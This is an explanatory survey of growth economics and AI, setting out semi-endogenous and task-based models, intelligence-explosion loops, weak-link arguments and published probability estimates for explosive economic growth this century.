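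Davidson offers a partial explanation of how this could work. When technology doubles, so does the cost of starting a firm. People start new firms until a firm's expected revenue only just covers that cost, so revenue per firm doubles too. If firms spend a constant share of revenue on research, research spending per firm also doubles. The amount of technology added each year therefore doubles whenever technology does, which makes growth exponential. Davidson thinks this explanation is incomplete, because Peretto's result holds even if starting a firm costs nothing.

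The Open Philanthropy report calls the paper an impressive technical contribution but gives several reasons to doubt it. In the model, the number of firms grows faster than the population, but in reality a few companies dominate search engines, chip production and many other industries. The model also implies that if a government banned new firms, output would become infinite at a finite date. If so, private investors do enormous long-run harm by starting companies, which is hard to believe.

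Davidson also suspects that the model has a hidden knife-edge. Each firm pays a fixed cost to produce anything, and Peretto assumes that this cost rises in exact proportion to technology. When Davidson asked, Peretto confirmed that growth would not be exponential if the cost rose with technology to the power 0.9. Nobody had fully worked through the mathematics. Exact proportionality may be reasonable, because otherwise fixed costs might end up as either none or all of a firm's costs. A review article had accepted Peretto's claim, while Growiec believed there must be a knife-edge somewhere. Davidson ended up slightly more inclined to expect exponential growth, since the model at least shows how market incentives could hold a parameter at the value such growth requires.

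### What the theory predicts without AI

Semi-endogenous theory predicts that if AI disappoints, growth will fall below the 2% a year that people often assume. If *g* = *rn*, growth slows when the research workforce grows more slowly, and the United Nations projects that population growth will slow considerably this century. In the example above, if the number of researchers grew 1% a year instead of 4%, technology would eventually grow 0.3% a year.

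If the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would slow gradually. With β = 3 and growth starting at 1.3%, the growth rate would halve in about 25 years and fall to a quarter of its starting value after about 75. Technology would keep improving, with no upper limit, but after a century it would be only 1.7 times as advanced as at the start, compared with 3.7 times if the number of researchers had kept growing 4% a year.

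For decades, countries have put a rising share of their people into research. John Fernald and Jones estimated in 2014 that this accounts for 58% of American growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, since the share of people doing research cannot go above 100% and people can spend only so many years in school. In 2017, Peter Kruse-Andersen used a semi-endogenous model to project that income per person would grow by an average of only 0.45% a year to 2100, even before allowing for slower population growth. In 2020, Jones reached a similar conclusion about slowing growth.

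Population growth slowed during the twentieth century, but income growth did not slow much with it. Davidson considers this only weak evidence against the theory, because research takes time to affect productivity, more countries had begun contributing to the frontier, and women and people of colour were entering jobs that had been closed to them. He adds that frontier growth seems to have slowed since 2000. These replies are reasonable, but a theory with so many offsetting influences is hard to test, and Davidson acknowledges that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is scarce.

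In his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson puts about 75% on semi-endogenous theory as the explanation of steady growth since 1900. He gives about 40% to world income per person growing less than 1.5% a year for the rest of this century, which is near the bottom of its recent range or below it. This is the most likely of his four outcomes, ahead of explosive growth at about 30% and growth within the recent range at about 25%. He would give slow growth a higher probability if he did not also see a 45% chance of AI able to do any remote job by 2080, which could add to the research workforce without population growth. If no such AI arrives, he puts the chance of slow growth at 65%, which is the 75% he gives to semi-endogenous theory minus ten points because weaker AI might still speed growth up. Davidson cautions that the exact figures are not at all robust, but he is confident that slow growth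 deserves a probability of more than 10%.

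## Theory: what happens when AI can replace workers and researchers

Davidson applied semi-endogenous growth theory to the case where AI does the research. Until about 1880, extra output led to more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. Falling birth rates then broke this loop. AI that can do people's work would restore it, because a richer economy can buy more AI workers whatever the birth rate.

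Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any human task for less than a person costs. Labour would then consist of people plus robots, and firms could invest in more robots as they do in other machines. Growth accelerated the last time higher output could increase the labour supply, so by default he expects it to accelerate again in this scenario.

### The condition for acceleration

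Suppose AI can do every job in production and research. Output is then

$$Y = A K^{1-f}$$

where *K* counts AI workers along with machines and buildings, and *f* is the weight of the inputs that nobody can add to, such as land. If a constant share of *K* does research, research effort grows as fast as capital does, and technology tends towards a growth rate of $r g_K$. If people invest a constant share *s* of output and machines last indefinitely, capital grows at the rate

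$$g_K = \frac{sY}{K} = s A K^{-f}$$

Better technology raises this rate, while adding capital to the same land lowers it. The rate therefore changes by $g_A - f g_K$ a year in proportional terms, which tends towards $(r - f) g_K$. Growth accelerates if *r* is greater than *f*. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition in different notation.

With *r* at one third and land's weight at 0.1, each doubling of capital eventually raises technology by 26%, while crowding lowers output per unit of capital by about 7%. Together, these effects raise output per unit of capital by about 18%, so capital grows 18% faster. If human labour is fixed too, *f* is about 0.65, crowding lowers output per unit of capital by 36%, and capital's growth rate falls by a fifth with each doubling. In today's economy, growth in the human workforce keeps output rising, but rising output does not cause that growth, so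 it cannot set off an acceleration.

The condition leaves a lot of room for error in β. If λ is 1 and *f* is 0.1, growth accelerates for any β below 10, and the American data suggest that β is about 3. A much larger *f*, the weight for land, would matter more. The economist Michael Kremer took one third as a high estimate, based on farmers' share-cropping contracts. That would lower the limit on β to 3 and put the economy right at the threshold.

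The condition is stricter if research depends on fixed inputs as much as production does. It becomes $r(1-f) > f$, which means *f* must be below 0.25. Davidson uses this version to study partial automation. To meet it, capital's share of income would have to pass 75%, compared with the 40% he takes as today's figure. He thinks this is unlikely within a couple of decades on current trends but possible by 2100. He puts limited weight on this threshold because it depends on σ being exactly 1.

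One objection is that growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century mainly because ideas became harder to find, rather than because birth rates fell. Davidson finds that in models where only people do research, the change in birth rates would have ended the acceleration for any φ below 1. If capital also does research and has a weight of 0.4, the change would have ended it only for φ below about −0.67. One model fitted to the past 10,000 years puts φ at 0.5, so steeper diminishing returns may have been part of the cause. This weakens the argument about AI less than it might seem, because the *r* of one third already comes from twentieth-century data and is still above 0.1.

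### How fast growth could rise

An economy can meet this condition and still take a long time to reach 30% growth. In the model above, with λ = 1, β = 3 and *f* = 0.1, growth takes roughly two centuries to rise from 3% to 30%, and about 45 years if it starts at 10%. Explosive growth this century therefore depends heavily on how much growth jumps when AI first replaces labour.

Increasing returns are the first of three arguments that Erdil and Besiroglu give for explosive growth. Their second argument is about this initial jump, and it needs no technological progress at all. If an AI worker is cheap enough, investment can multiply the workforce very quickly. With today's American technology, capital stock and workforce, they calculate that growth exceeds 30% if

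$$c \leq 150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where *c* is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work and *s* is the share of output invested. They estimate *c* at about 15,000 dollars, from 2023 chip prices and a guess that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The economy would then have to invest 20% of output, which is normal for a Western country.

The result depends heavily on these inputs. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Erdil and Besiroglu expect falling chip prices to help, since the cost of computing was halving about every two and a half years. They also assume that chips wear out slowly. If 30% wear out each year, the required investment doubles to 40% of output, a rate some East Asian countries have reached. They leave out robot bodies, too. Adding an industrial robot,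 which cost around $100,000, to every AI worker would push required investment above 80% of output, so the calculation is more convincing for office work than for construction or nursing.

The third argument is that automation could give output a large one-off boost even if people still had to do some tasks. By their estimate, output could rise about 100-fold if people still did a tenth of tasks. That would mean growth of 30% a year if the rise took 18 years, but less than 5% a year if it took a century.

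### Automating production or research alone

Davidson also considers AI that takes over only one side of the economy. The table uses *r* = 1/3 and a weight of 0.1 for land.

| What AI can do | Growth keeps accelerating if | Result with these values |
|---|---|---|
| Production only | No input is fixed (*f* = 0) | Growth settles at ten times the growth rate of technology |
| Research only | *r* is above 1 | A temporary boost, then slower growth |
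| Production and research | *r* is above *f* | Growth keeps accelerating |

If AI does all production but people still do the research, technology might improve by 1% a year. Capital growth then settles at 10% a year, the rate at which crowding offsets that improvement. This is short of explosive, but about three times today's rate. If AI does only the research, output still depends on the number of human workers. The economy can pay for more AI researchers only as fast as technology raises those workers' output, and with *r* at one third, that is too slow to keep up with the growing difficulty of research.

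This result appears in Trammell and Korinek's survey, as revised in September 2025. They expect growth to rise dramatically once machines can build more machines, even if research is not automated. Automating research would speed up the change but might not produce it alone. The 2023 abstract said more simply that sufficiently advanced AI was likely both to "self-replicate" and to "self-improve". In the revised version, Trammell and Korinek also expect labour's share of income to plummet, but they leave open whether wages would rise or fall. If output rose 100-fold while labour's share fell from 60% to 0.6%, for instance, total wages would be unchanged.

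Davidson doubts that AI would stay confined to research for long. Working out how to automate a task is research, so AI researchers could help automate production, which would move the economy from the second row of the table to the third. This argument seems strong for tasks that need only better software. Where automating a task requires new factories or physical trials, it could take much longer.

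### AI that improves AI on fixed hardware

AI research could also speed itself up before the rest of the economy changes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems add to the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. In the software-only case, hardware stays fixed.

Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, measured as the work it does per unit of computing power. If *S* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. Research effort is then proportional to *S*, and the equation for new ideas gives

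$$g_S \propto S^{\lambda} S^{-\beta} = S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress speeds up only if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. This is the earlier condition with *f* equal to 1, because all the hardware counts as a fixed input.

Suppose β is 3 and λ is 1 in both loops. After technology doubles, maintaining the same rate of progress takes eight times as much research. On fixed hardware, the doubling provides only twice as much research, so progress slows to a quarter of its former rate. The wider economy can instead build eight times as many AI workers. Because the amount of land stays the same, this lowers the output of each unit of capital, but only by 19%, so with technology doubled, each unit still produces 62% more than before. Diminishing returns can therefore stop the software loop while the economic loop keeps accelerating.

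But software may have a different *r* from the whole economy. If β were 0.8, each doubling of software would make progress about 15% faster. Forethought judges that *r* is probably above 1 for AI software, and that AI could then become dramatically more advanced within months. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats this as plausible but finds the evidence inconclusive. It adds that computing power will probably keep growing, which makes the fixed-hardware assumption conservative.

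The basic model also assumes that enough copies of a weak AI can match any researcher, which may overstate the strength of the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, by the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the research an AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Greater efficiency works like adding more AI researchers, but extra copies don't help with a task that none of them can do.

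The software and economic loops can also reinforce each other. If every doubling of software earns enough money to buy half a doubling of research hardware, effort grows as *S* to the power 1.5, and *r* has to exceed only two thirds. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of interaction in an economy with many sectors, where research in one sector can make research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. A simple simulation in the paper, based on trends in AI progress, automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and reaches a singularity within six years. Slow tasks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The simulation starts with software research already automated, so the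 six years are not a forecast of when such AI will arrive.

### The objection from infinite output

When *r* is greater than *f*, the equations predict infinite output at a finite date. Robert Solow remarked that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually exceed any bound, and quite another to say it will do so "before Christmas". Because infinite output is impossible, one might reasonably distrust all the model's other predictions.

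Davidson replies that scientific theories often work only within limits. Newton's mechanics, for example, fails near the speed of light but still describes a thrown ball. Growth would also eventually stop accelerating, because once people used physical resources about as well as possible, further investment would add little. Some models reach explosive growth without infinite output. In one such model, AI automates production, no input is fixed, and technology improves at a steady 2% a year. The growth rate eventually doubles about every 35 years, but output is finite on every date.

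Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. Even if the economy never became more energy-efficient, output could grow 30% a year for 26 years before reaching that limit. The impossibility of infinite output is therefore weak evidence against explosive growth this century. But the equations don't show where they stop applying, and growth might level off at 10% a year, well before output reaches any physical limit.

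### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson allows for this uncertainty when he estimates the chance of explosive growth by 2100. For this estimate, explosive growth means that GWP per person grows faster than 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100. He calculates the chance by multiplying three probabilities.

The first is a chance of about 45% that a "virtual worker", AI that can do any remote job as well as a top human worker, will exist by 2080. He chose 2080 because in the growth models, growth can take a few decades to reach 30% after such AI arrives. He averages three estimates: 50% from Cotra's method (given 70% of the weight), 45% from a survey of AI researchers (15% of the weight), and 15% from his own earlier study of historical analogies (15% of the weight). The result is 44%.

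Davidson's second estimate is an 80% probability that such AI would tend to produce explosive growth if nothing unforeseen got in the way. He starts with the 80% weight he puts on theories in which ideas drive growth. He raises it to 90% because some other theories also predict explosive growth, then lowers it back to 80% in case none of the models holds once machines can replace people entirely.

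The third is a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck keeps growth below 30%, though he says he did very little research on this. If a bottleneck appears, he thinks there is an 80% chance that growth will already have passed 5%.

Together these give 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 27%. A small chance of explosive growth without such AI brings the total to about 28%, which he rounds to 30%. He writes that on a different day he might have said anything from 15% to 60%. The estimate would rise to about 60% if the AI were certain to arrive by 2080, and fall to about 18% if the chance of a bottleneck were 50% instead of 25%. The 60% is Davidson's estimate conditional on advanced AI, though he says he would have picked about 75% if he had estimated it directly. Erdil and Besiroglu mistakenly describe the 30% as the conditional figure.

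In his main text, he says only that the chance is above 10%. He gets this by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that it leads to explosive growth. The 10% is a minimum he is confident in, so it is consistent with his rough best guess of a 30% chance of explosive growth.

### Nine reasons it might not happen

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the chance that each of nine objections would, by itself, block explosive growth.

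| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | Restrictions would have to last for decades across most of the world |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% | Built-up land covers only about 1.5% of habitable land |
| Automation happens slowly | 10–33% | The last tasks to be automated bring the largest gains |
| AI is too unreliable or hard to control | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
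| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Official estimates in rich countries have had little consistent bias |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | Adding cheap AI workers could be enough |
| People prefer human-made goods and services | 1–10% | The preference would have to cover much of the economy |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them made labour accumulable |
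| Physical limits | 1–10% | The economy is far from reaching them |

On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain's attempt to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country between the 1780s and the 1840s. Smugglers got both out, and the government eventually repealed the bans. The comparison is imperfect because a modern government could more easily monitor a few enormous data centres. Erdil and Besiroglu partly concede this, but they expect control to become harder as training AI gets cheaper.

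If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none would block explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are correlated, which would make it more likely that none of them blocks explosive growth. If large numbers of capable AI systems turn out to be very good at solving problems, they could find ways around several obstacles at once, and if not, several obstacles might remain.

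They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (33–66%) if AI can do nearly all human work, and they consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. Davidson's 60% falls within the 33–66% range, but the agreement is not strong confirmation because both estimates use the same kind of growth model and the same measurement of *r*. They also give roughly even odds that automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. With a conditional chance of at most 66%, this implies that they put the chance of the automation itself at about three quarters or more.

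## Theory: tasks that stay slow and hold back growth

Most of the models above describe AI that can do every job in production, research or both. But AI will probably learn some tasks long before others, and many economists expect slow change because of the period when AI can do only some of them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' growth forecasts to this issue.

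### An economy made of tasks

Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Charles Jones set out a widely used model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 working paper that became a book chapter in 2019. They treat AI as the latest stage in a process of automation that has gone on for at least 200 years. Output depends on a large number of tasks, and at any time machines do some of them and people do the rest:

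$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the amount of task *i* that people or machines complete, and σ is now the elasticity between tasks instead of between capital and labour. If σ is below 1, the exponent inside the brackets is negative, so the terms for plentiful tasks shrink towards zero and the scarce tasks, the weak links, determine output. Jones gives radiology as an example. Reading scans is only part of the job, so radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them.

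Weak links also change prices. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. The musicians' wages have to keep up with wages in industries where machines have raised output per worker, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

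Suppose computing and nursing each take half of all spending, and σ is 0.5. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, its share of spending falls to 24%, and another tenfold fall in price takes it to 9%. Each improvement therefore affects a smaller part of the economy than the last. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that something like this has happened to real computers. A chip holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The share did rise in the late 1990s, so new uses can outweigh falling prices for a while. William Nordhaus had proposed watching such shares for signs of approaching explosive growth.

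In the task model, the long-run effect of automation depends on how far it goes:

| Tasks that machines do | Effect in production | Effect in research |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | A one-off gain, after which growth depends on progress in the remaining tasks | A one-off gain, after which progress depends on the number of researchers |
| A steadily rising share that never reaches 100% | Steady growth | The same as a steadily growing number of researchers |
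| All of them | Growth speeds up without limit if technology keeps improving | Output can become infinite at a finite date if machines also do all production |

The middle row is the least obvious. Suppose that each year machines take over 1% of the tasks people still do, and nothing else improves. With σ at 0.5, income per person grows 2% a year. Half of that growth comes from having 1% more workers on each remaining task, and half from having fewer scarce tasks. In general, if machines take over a fraction *x* of the remaining tasks each year, growth is *x*/(1 − σ). Capital's share of income can stay constant, because machines do more tasks while the tasks they already do get cheaper. This helps explain how a century of automation could leave both growth and capital's share roughly unchanged.

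Automating research at the same rate is equivalent to growing the research workforce by 2% a year. If the returns to research, *r*, are one third, technology improves by about 0.7% a year without additional human researchers.

### What it is worth to make some tasks free

The equation also gives the gain from making a group of tasks infinitely productive. Let *s* be the group's present share of costs. In a competitive market, this is also the group's share of the total inside the brackets. When the group's output becomes infinite, its part of that total drops to zero, and the total falls to 1 − *s* of its old value. If nothing else changes, output rises by the factor

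$$(1-s)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The exponent is negative, so the factor is above 1, but it is finite as long as σ is below 1. The table applies the formula to software (about 2% of American GDP), all cognitive work (about a third, according to Jones and Tonetti), and half of the economy.

| σ | Gain from infinite software (2%) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (33%) | Gain from half of all tasks |
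|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.67 | 4% | 125% | 300% |

In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Jones said that infinite software would make people just 2% richer. That figure is correct if σ is 0.5, but the formula gives about half as much with the σ of 0.3 that he and Tonetti had adopted by March. The calculation also assumes that nobody uses the extra software to automate other tasks or do research. The 2% is therefore the gain from an unlimited supply of what software does today, and AI that could write any program might be worth much more.

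Ben Jones and Davidson applied the same reasoning to making half of all tasks infinitely productive. Ben Jones said income would rise by 50%, while Davidson calculated that it would rise fourfold. The formula gives a 50% rise if σ is about 0.37, a twofold rise if it is 1/2, and a fourfold rise if it is 2/3. All of these values are close to published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite one study that finds 0.5 to 0.7, another that finds 0.4 to 0.5, and a literature survey that argues for an average of 0.3. They treat such estimates as upper limits for σ between tasks, because firms can also respond to a change in wages by automating more tasks.

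The answers could also differ because the formula leaves the same workers and machines on the remaining tasks, although automation frees the ones that used to do the rest. If they could all move, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − *s*). If half the tasks are automated, this doubles the result, so a σ of 1/2 also gives Davidson's fourfold rise. Ben Jones's 50% would then be too low for any σ, because moving everyone to the remaining half of the tasks would alone double output. His figure makes more sense over a few years, since a programmer cannot quickly become an electrician, but it seems too low over several decades. Free movement also explains the 100-fold gain Erdil and Besiroglu expect when people still do a tenth of tasks. With a σ of 1/2, the gain would be only tenfold if nobody moved.

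Each of these gains happens only once, but a large one that comes quickly can still bring explosive growth for a time. A tenfold rise in output over ten years is about 26% a year, just short of the 30% threshold, and a fourfold rise is about 15% a year. With σ at 0.5, a tenfold gain requires automating tasks that make up 90% of costs if the freed workers stay idle, or 68% if they all move to the remaining tasks. With σ at 0.3, the figures are 99.5% and 80%. Very fast growth is therefore still possible with weak links, but only if AI automates most of the economy within about a decade.

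Weak links also make failures damaging. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports a calculation by Jones and Tonetti for tasks worth 1% of GDP. Making those tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1%, while making them a tenth as productive immediately cuts output by 68%. These numbers imply a σ of 0.2. With σ at 0.5, the loss would be about 8%, so the size of the danger is very uncertain. Jones concludes that weak links could bring AI's risks sooner than its benefits, for instance if someone used a powerful AI to hack the financial system.

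### How much automation has contributed to growth

Aghion and his co-authors showed what automation could do in theory. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure automation's effects in the United States since 1950 and used the results to simulate the future. They revised their paper several times during 2026, and in the March version they warn that the numbers may change. In November they released it as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. The figures below come from the March version unless another date is given.

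In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. At that moment the firm gains nothing, because the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. This gives an equation for TFP growth:

$$g_{TFP} = \text{baseline} + s_K\,(g_{\text{machines}} - g_{\text{people}})$$

The baseline covers improvements in people's own productivity and everything unrelated to automation. Capital's share of income, $s_K$, measures how much of the economy benefits from the faster improvement of machines.

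To use the equation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast tasks had been automated. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each of several industries and estimate how far each had been automated in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, about 1.7% of the tasks still done by people were automated.

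Automation's contribution to workers' productivity works out at 2.4% a year, which is 1.7% divided by 1 − σ, with σ at 0.3. After an adjustment for labour's share of income, the data show a rise of 2.3%, leaving a baseline of −0.1%. TFP grew 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. This is a minimum, and it assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

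Jones and Tonetti also calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared, because the tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered. This is strong evidence for weak links if the inputs are right, but it depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the baseline rises to 1.1% a year and the minimum advantage of machines falls to 0.1 points, so automation need not have contributed much. The result also depends on σ. The lost growth is at least 57% when σ is 0.1, and 134% when it is 0.5, the value they used in January, which means productivity would have fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution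 at around half of past growth.

### Simulated growth to 2040 and beyond

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Ideas make machines better, which leads firms to automate more tasks in both production and research. This raises output, which funds more research. They set λ to 1 and φ to −2, which makes *r* one third, and assume that people's own productivity at each task improves by 0.5% a year.

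In the slower version of the model, AI continues the pattern of past automation, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 percentage points.

| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
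| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income if machines eventually do every task | Explodes, but only after about 2100 | Becomes infinite before 2060 |

In the slower version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In slides from January, Jones and Tonetti had put the gain at 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. For about 75 years, the path is almost the same whether or not machines can eventually do every task. After that, growth explodes if machines take over everything, but falls to 0.5% a year if people must always do some tasks, because the economy can then grow only as fast as people improve at those tasks.

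There is also a middle case, in which the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth then settles at

$$g = \frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

where *n* is population growth and Φ measures how strongly automation and research reinforce each other. With *n* at 1% and their estimate of 0.95 for Φ, long-run growth is 19% a year, though the economy takes more than a century to approach it. This figure is fragile. If Φ were 0.9, long-run growth would be 9%, and if Φ reached 1, growth would explode. In January, Jones and Tonetti had put Φ at 1.40, which made income infinite after about 178 years.

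By May, the faster version had become faster still, with growth reaching 13% by 2040. Jones called it "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. This scenario supports a large part of the case for explosive growth, because income becomes infinite before 2060 even with strong weak links, and growth must pass 30% before then. But the scenario starts with growth at more than twice the American average, and nothing like that has appeared in the growth figures so far. Its dates are therefore probably too early, unless growth jumps soon.

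According to a note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese translation of his essay on AI and the economy, Jones took leave from Stanford to become an employee of the AI company Anthropic on 30 June 2026. Anthropic first approached him after he had finished the essay.

### Disputes over the pace of automation

Bayesian Investor, a blogger who had heard Jones speak, wrote *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) in reply. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and disputes the model's assumptions that production needs a fixed set of tasks and that machines will take over the remaining ones slowly. The paper's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many different tasks. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030, and thinks this forecast accounts for nearly all of the disagreement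 about growth.

In the model, if capital's share of income stays stable, income per person grows each year by about 0.5% plus *x*/(1 − σ), where *x* is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over that year. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires *x* to be about 21%, which would halve the number of tasks left to humans roughly every three years. The historical rate is 1.7%, and even in the computer industry it was only 4.2%. Lowering σ to 0.2, the value Bayesian Investor found in a later version of the paper, raises the required rate to about 24%.

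Bayesian Investor's main evidence that automation could go this fast is a graph by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which shows AI completing longer and longer tasks. The blogger argues that this trend will extend to physical work. That is possible, but AI may be able to do a task long before it does it everywhere. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the American defence agency DARPA held a race for them in 2005. He and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to overtake people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

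The blogger also argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are things like energy instead of human labour. This is only partly right, because an economy short of electricity still grows slowly if nothing can replace electricity, and σ measures how much that shortage hurts. Energy differs from labour mainly in that a richer economy can build more power stations, while extra income no longer produces more workers.

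Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing old tasks, which weakens the objection to their fixed set of tasks. Farmers have always tilled soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Jones and Tonetti also considered letting firms invent new products that require new tasks, and found that this complicated the model but led to many of the same predictions. The fixed list does cause a problem for their measurements, because they told ChatGPT to include only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today. Leaving out work that disappeared completely may make past automation look slower than it was, while leaving out newer human work may make it look faster.

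In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect faster growth than in the slower simulation but much slower growth than Bayesian Investor does. They believe that an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

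## Historical data: fitting curves to 12,000 years of output

The simulations above depend on guesses about how quickly machines will take over human tasks. Some researchers have avoided such guesses by fitting a curve to past population or output and extending it into the future.

### The hyperbolic equation

Most of these curves come from one equation:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = a\,Y^{1+b}$$

In the equation $dY/dt = aY^{1+b}$, *Y* is the size of the economy, or of the population, and *a* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, $g = aY^b$. If *b* is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *b* is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. For any *b* above 0, growth is hyperbolic and *Y* reaches infinity at a finite date.

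To find that date, note that when *Y* grows at rate *g*, $Y^b$ grows at rate *bg*. The growth rate therefore rises by a proportion *bg* each year:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = b\,g^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{g}\right) = -b$$

The quantity 1/*g* falls by *b* every year. When it reaches zero, growth is infinite, so the time left is

$$\frac{1}{b\,g}$$

With *b* at 0.5 and growth at 3%, 1/*g* is about 33 and falls by 0.5 a year, so it reaches zero, and output becomes infinite, after about 67 years. Growth passes 30% after 60 years, when 1/*g* has fallen to 3.3 and output has risen 100-fold. If *b* were 0.1, output would take 333 years to become infinite. The date depends only on *b* and the current growth rate, so an error in either one changes it a lot.

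### A doomsday in November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied this equation to world population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, suggested that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might then cope better with nature and grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found that this formula fitted best:

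$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Here *b* is almost exactly 1, and the formula's typical error is about 7%. The formula gives an infinite population on 13 November 2026 (2026.87), give or take five and a half years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict this date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

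The prediction has failed, since the world has only a little over 8 billion people. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. But by then the formula required population to grow 3% a year, and actual growth had peaked at 2.1% in 1968. Growth rates are the better test because a total can stay close to a curve for decades after its growth rate has diverged from the curve's.

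### Kremer's explanation and his isolated regions

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave an economic reason for the pattern. He assumed that everybody has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population expands until income falls back to subsistence, so better technology leads to more people. Together these assumptions make the population growth rate proportional to population, so *b* is 1.

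If research gets harder as technology advances, *b* is lower. In the version of the model with capital, *b* equals one minus β times land's weight in production, where β is the rate at which research gets harder. With β at 3, the value suggested by American data, *b* is 0.7 if land's weight is 0.1 and zero if it is one third. Hyperbolic growth is therefore possible even with steeply diminishing returns to research, but only if land's weight is small.

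Kremer also looked for evidence that larger populations invent more. Comparing modern countries doesn't test this, because they borrow technology from each other. Belgium, for example, is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) although it has fewer people. But at the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several inhabited regions off from one another for thousands of years. Kremer compared five of them: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, off Tasmania. Davidson reports that the regions rank in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE.

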